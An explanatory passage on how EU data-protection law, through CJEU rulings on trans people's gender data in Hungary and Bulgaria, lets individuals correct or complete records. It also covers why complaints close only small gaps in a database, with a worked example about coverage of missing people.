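The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) describes the case of VP, an Iranian trans man to whom Hungary granted refugee status in 2014 because of his transgender identity. He had given the authorities medical certificates stating that he was a man, but they registered him as female. In 2022 he asked them to correct the entry and, according to International Law Observer's *CJEU Rules in Favor of Trans Refugee Seeking Gender Identity Correction*, his name. They refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

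The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public authorities to correct inaccurate data on gender identity. Hungary had to comply even though its law had no procedure for recognising transgender people. An authority may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but may never demand proof of surgery.

Whether an entry is accurate depends on why the authority collected the data. The court said that if the purpose was to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to the gender he lived in, not the one recorded at birth. It left the Hungarian court to determine what the purpose was.

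This test leaves room for dispute. In *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, Szabó (2026) describes a later case in which a trans woman asked Hungary to correct her entry in its register of personal data and addresses. Hungary's supreme court refused, reasoning that the "sex" entry was accurate because the register copies it from the birth register, which records sex at birth. Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer, replies that officials use the register to identify people in the present, so the entry should describe them as they are now. The two sides disagree about whether a field's purpose depends on the source of its contents or on how officials use it. Szabó's argument seems closer to the reasoning in Deldits, but the Hungarian decisions had not yet been published when he wrote, so his summary is the main account of them.

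In March 2026 the EU court went further for people who have moved between countries. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-43/24* (2026) concerned a Bulgarian trans woman living in Italy. Bulgarian law did not allow any change to her recorded sex. The court said that a member state must allow changes to gender data in its civil registers for citizens who have used their right to live elsewhere in the EU. The ruling applies to the birth record itself, but it is based on freedom of movement, so it doesn't directly cover a Hungarian who has never left Hungary.

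The right to correct one's data may also help when an entry is incomplete. *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), quotes the court as saying that people can have incomplete data about themselves completed, depending on the purpose of the record. If a database credited River with only half of xyr work, xe might have a claim. The right seems much less likely to oblige a database to create an entry for someone about whom it holds no data.

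Either way, River has to know that something is wrong. VP knew what the asylum register recorded about him, but River may never have heard of the database, and its operators don't normally contact the people it missed. EU law also gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them, but they have to know which organisation to ask.

Complaints will therefore fix only a small part of most gaps. Suppose one in five of the 50 missing people in the second group discovers the omission, and half of those ask for a correction. Even if every request succeeds, coverage rises only from 75% to 77.5%. The people who ask are also likely to be those with the time and confidence, and a trans person who fears exposure may stay silent. An organisation that audits its own database can find the other 45 and ask whether they want to be included.
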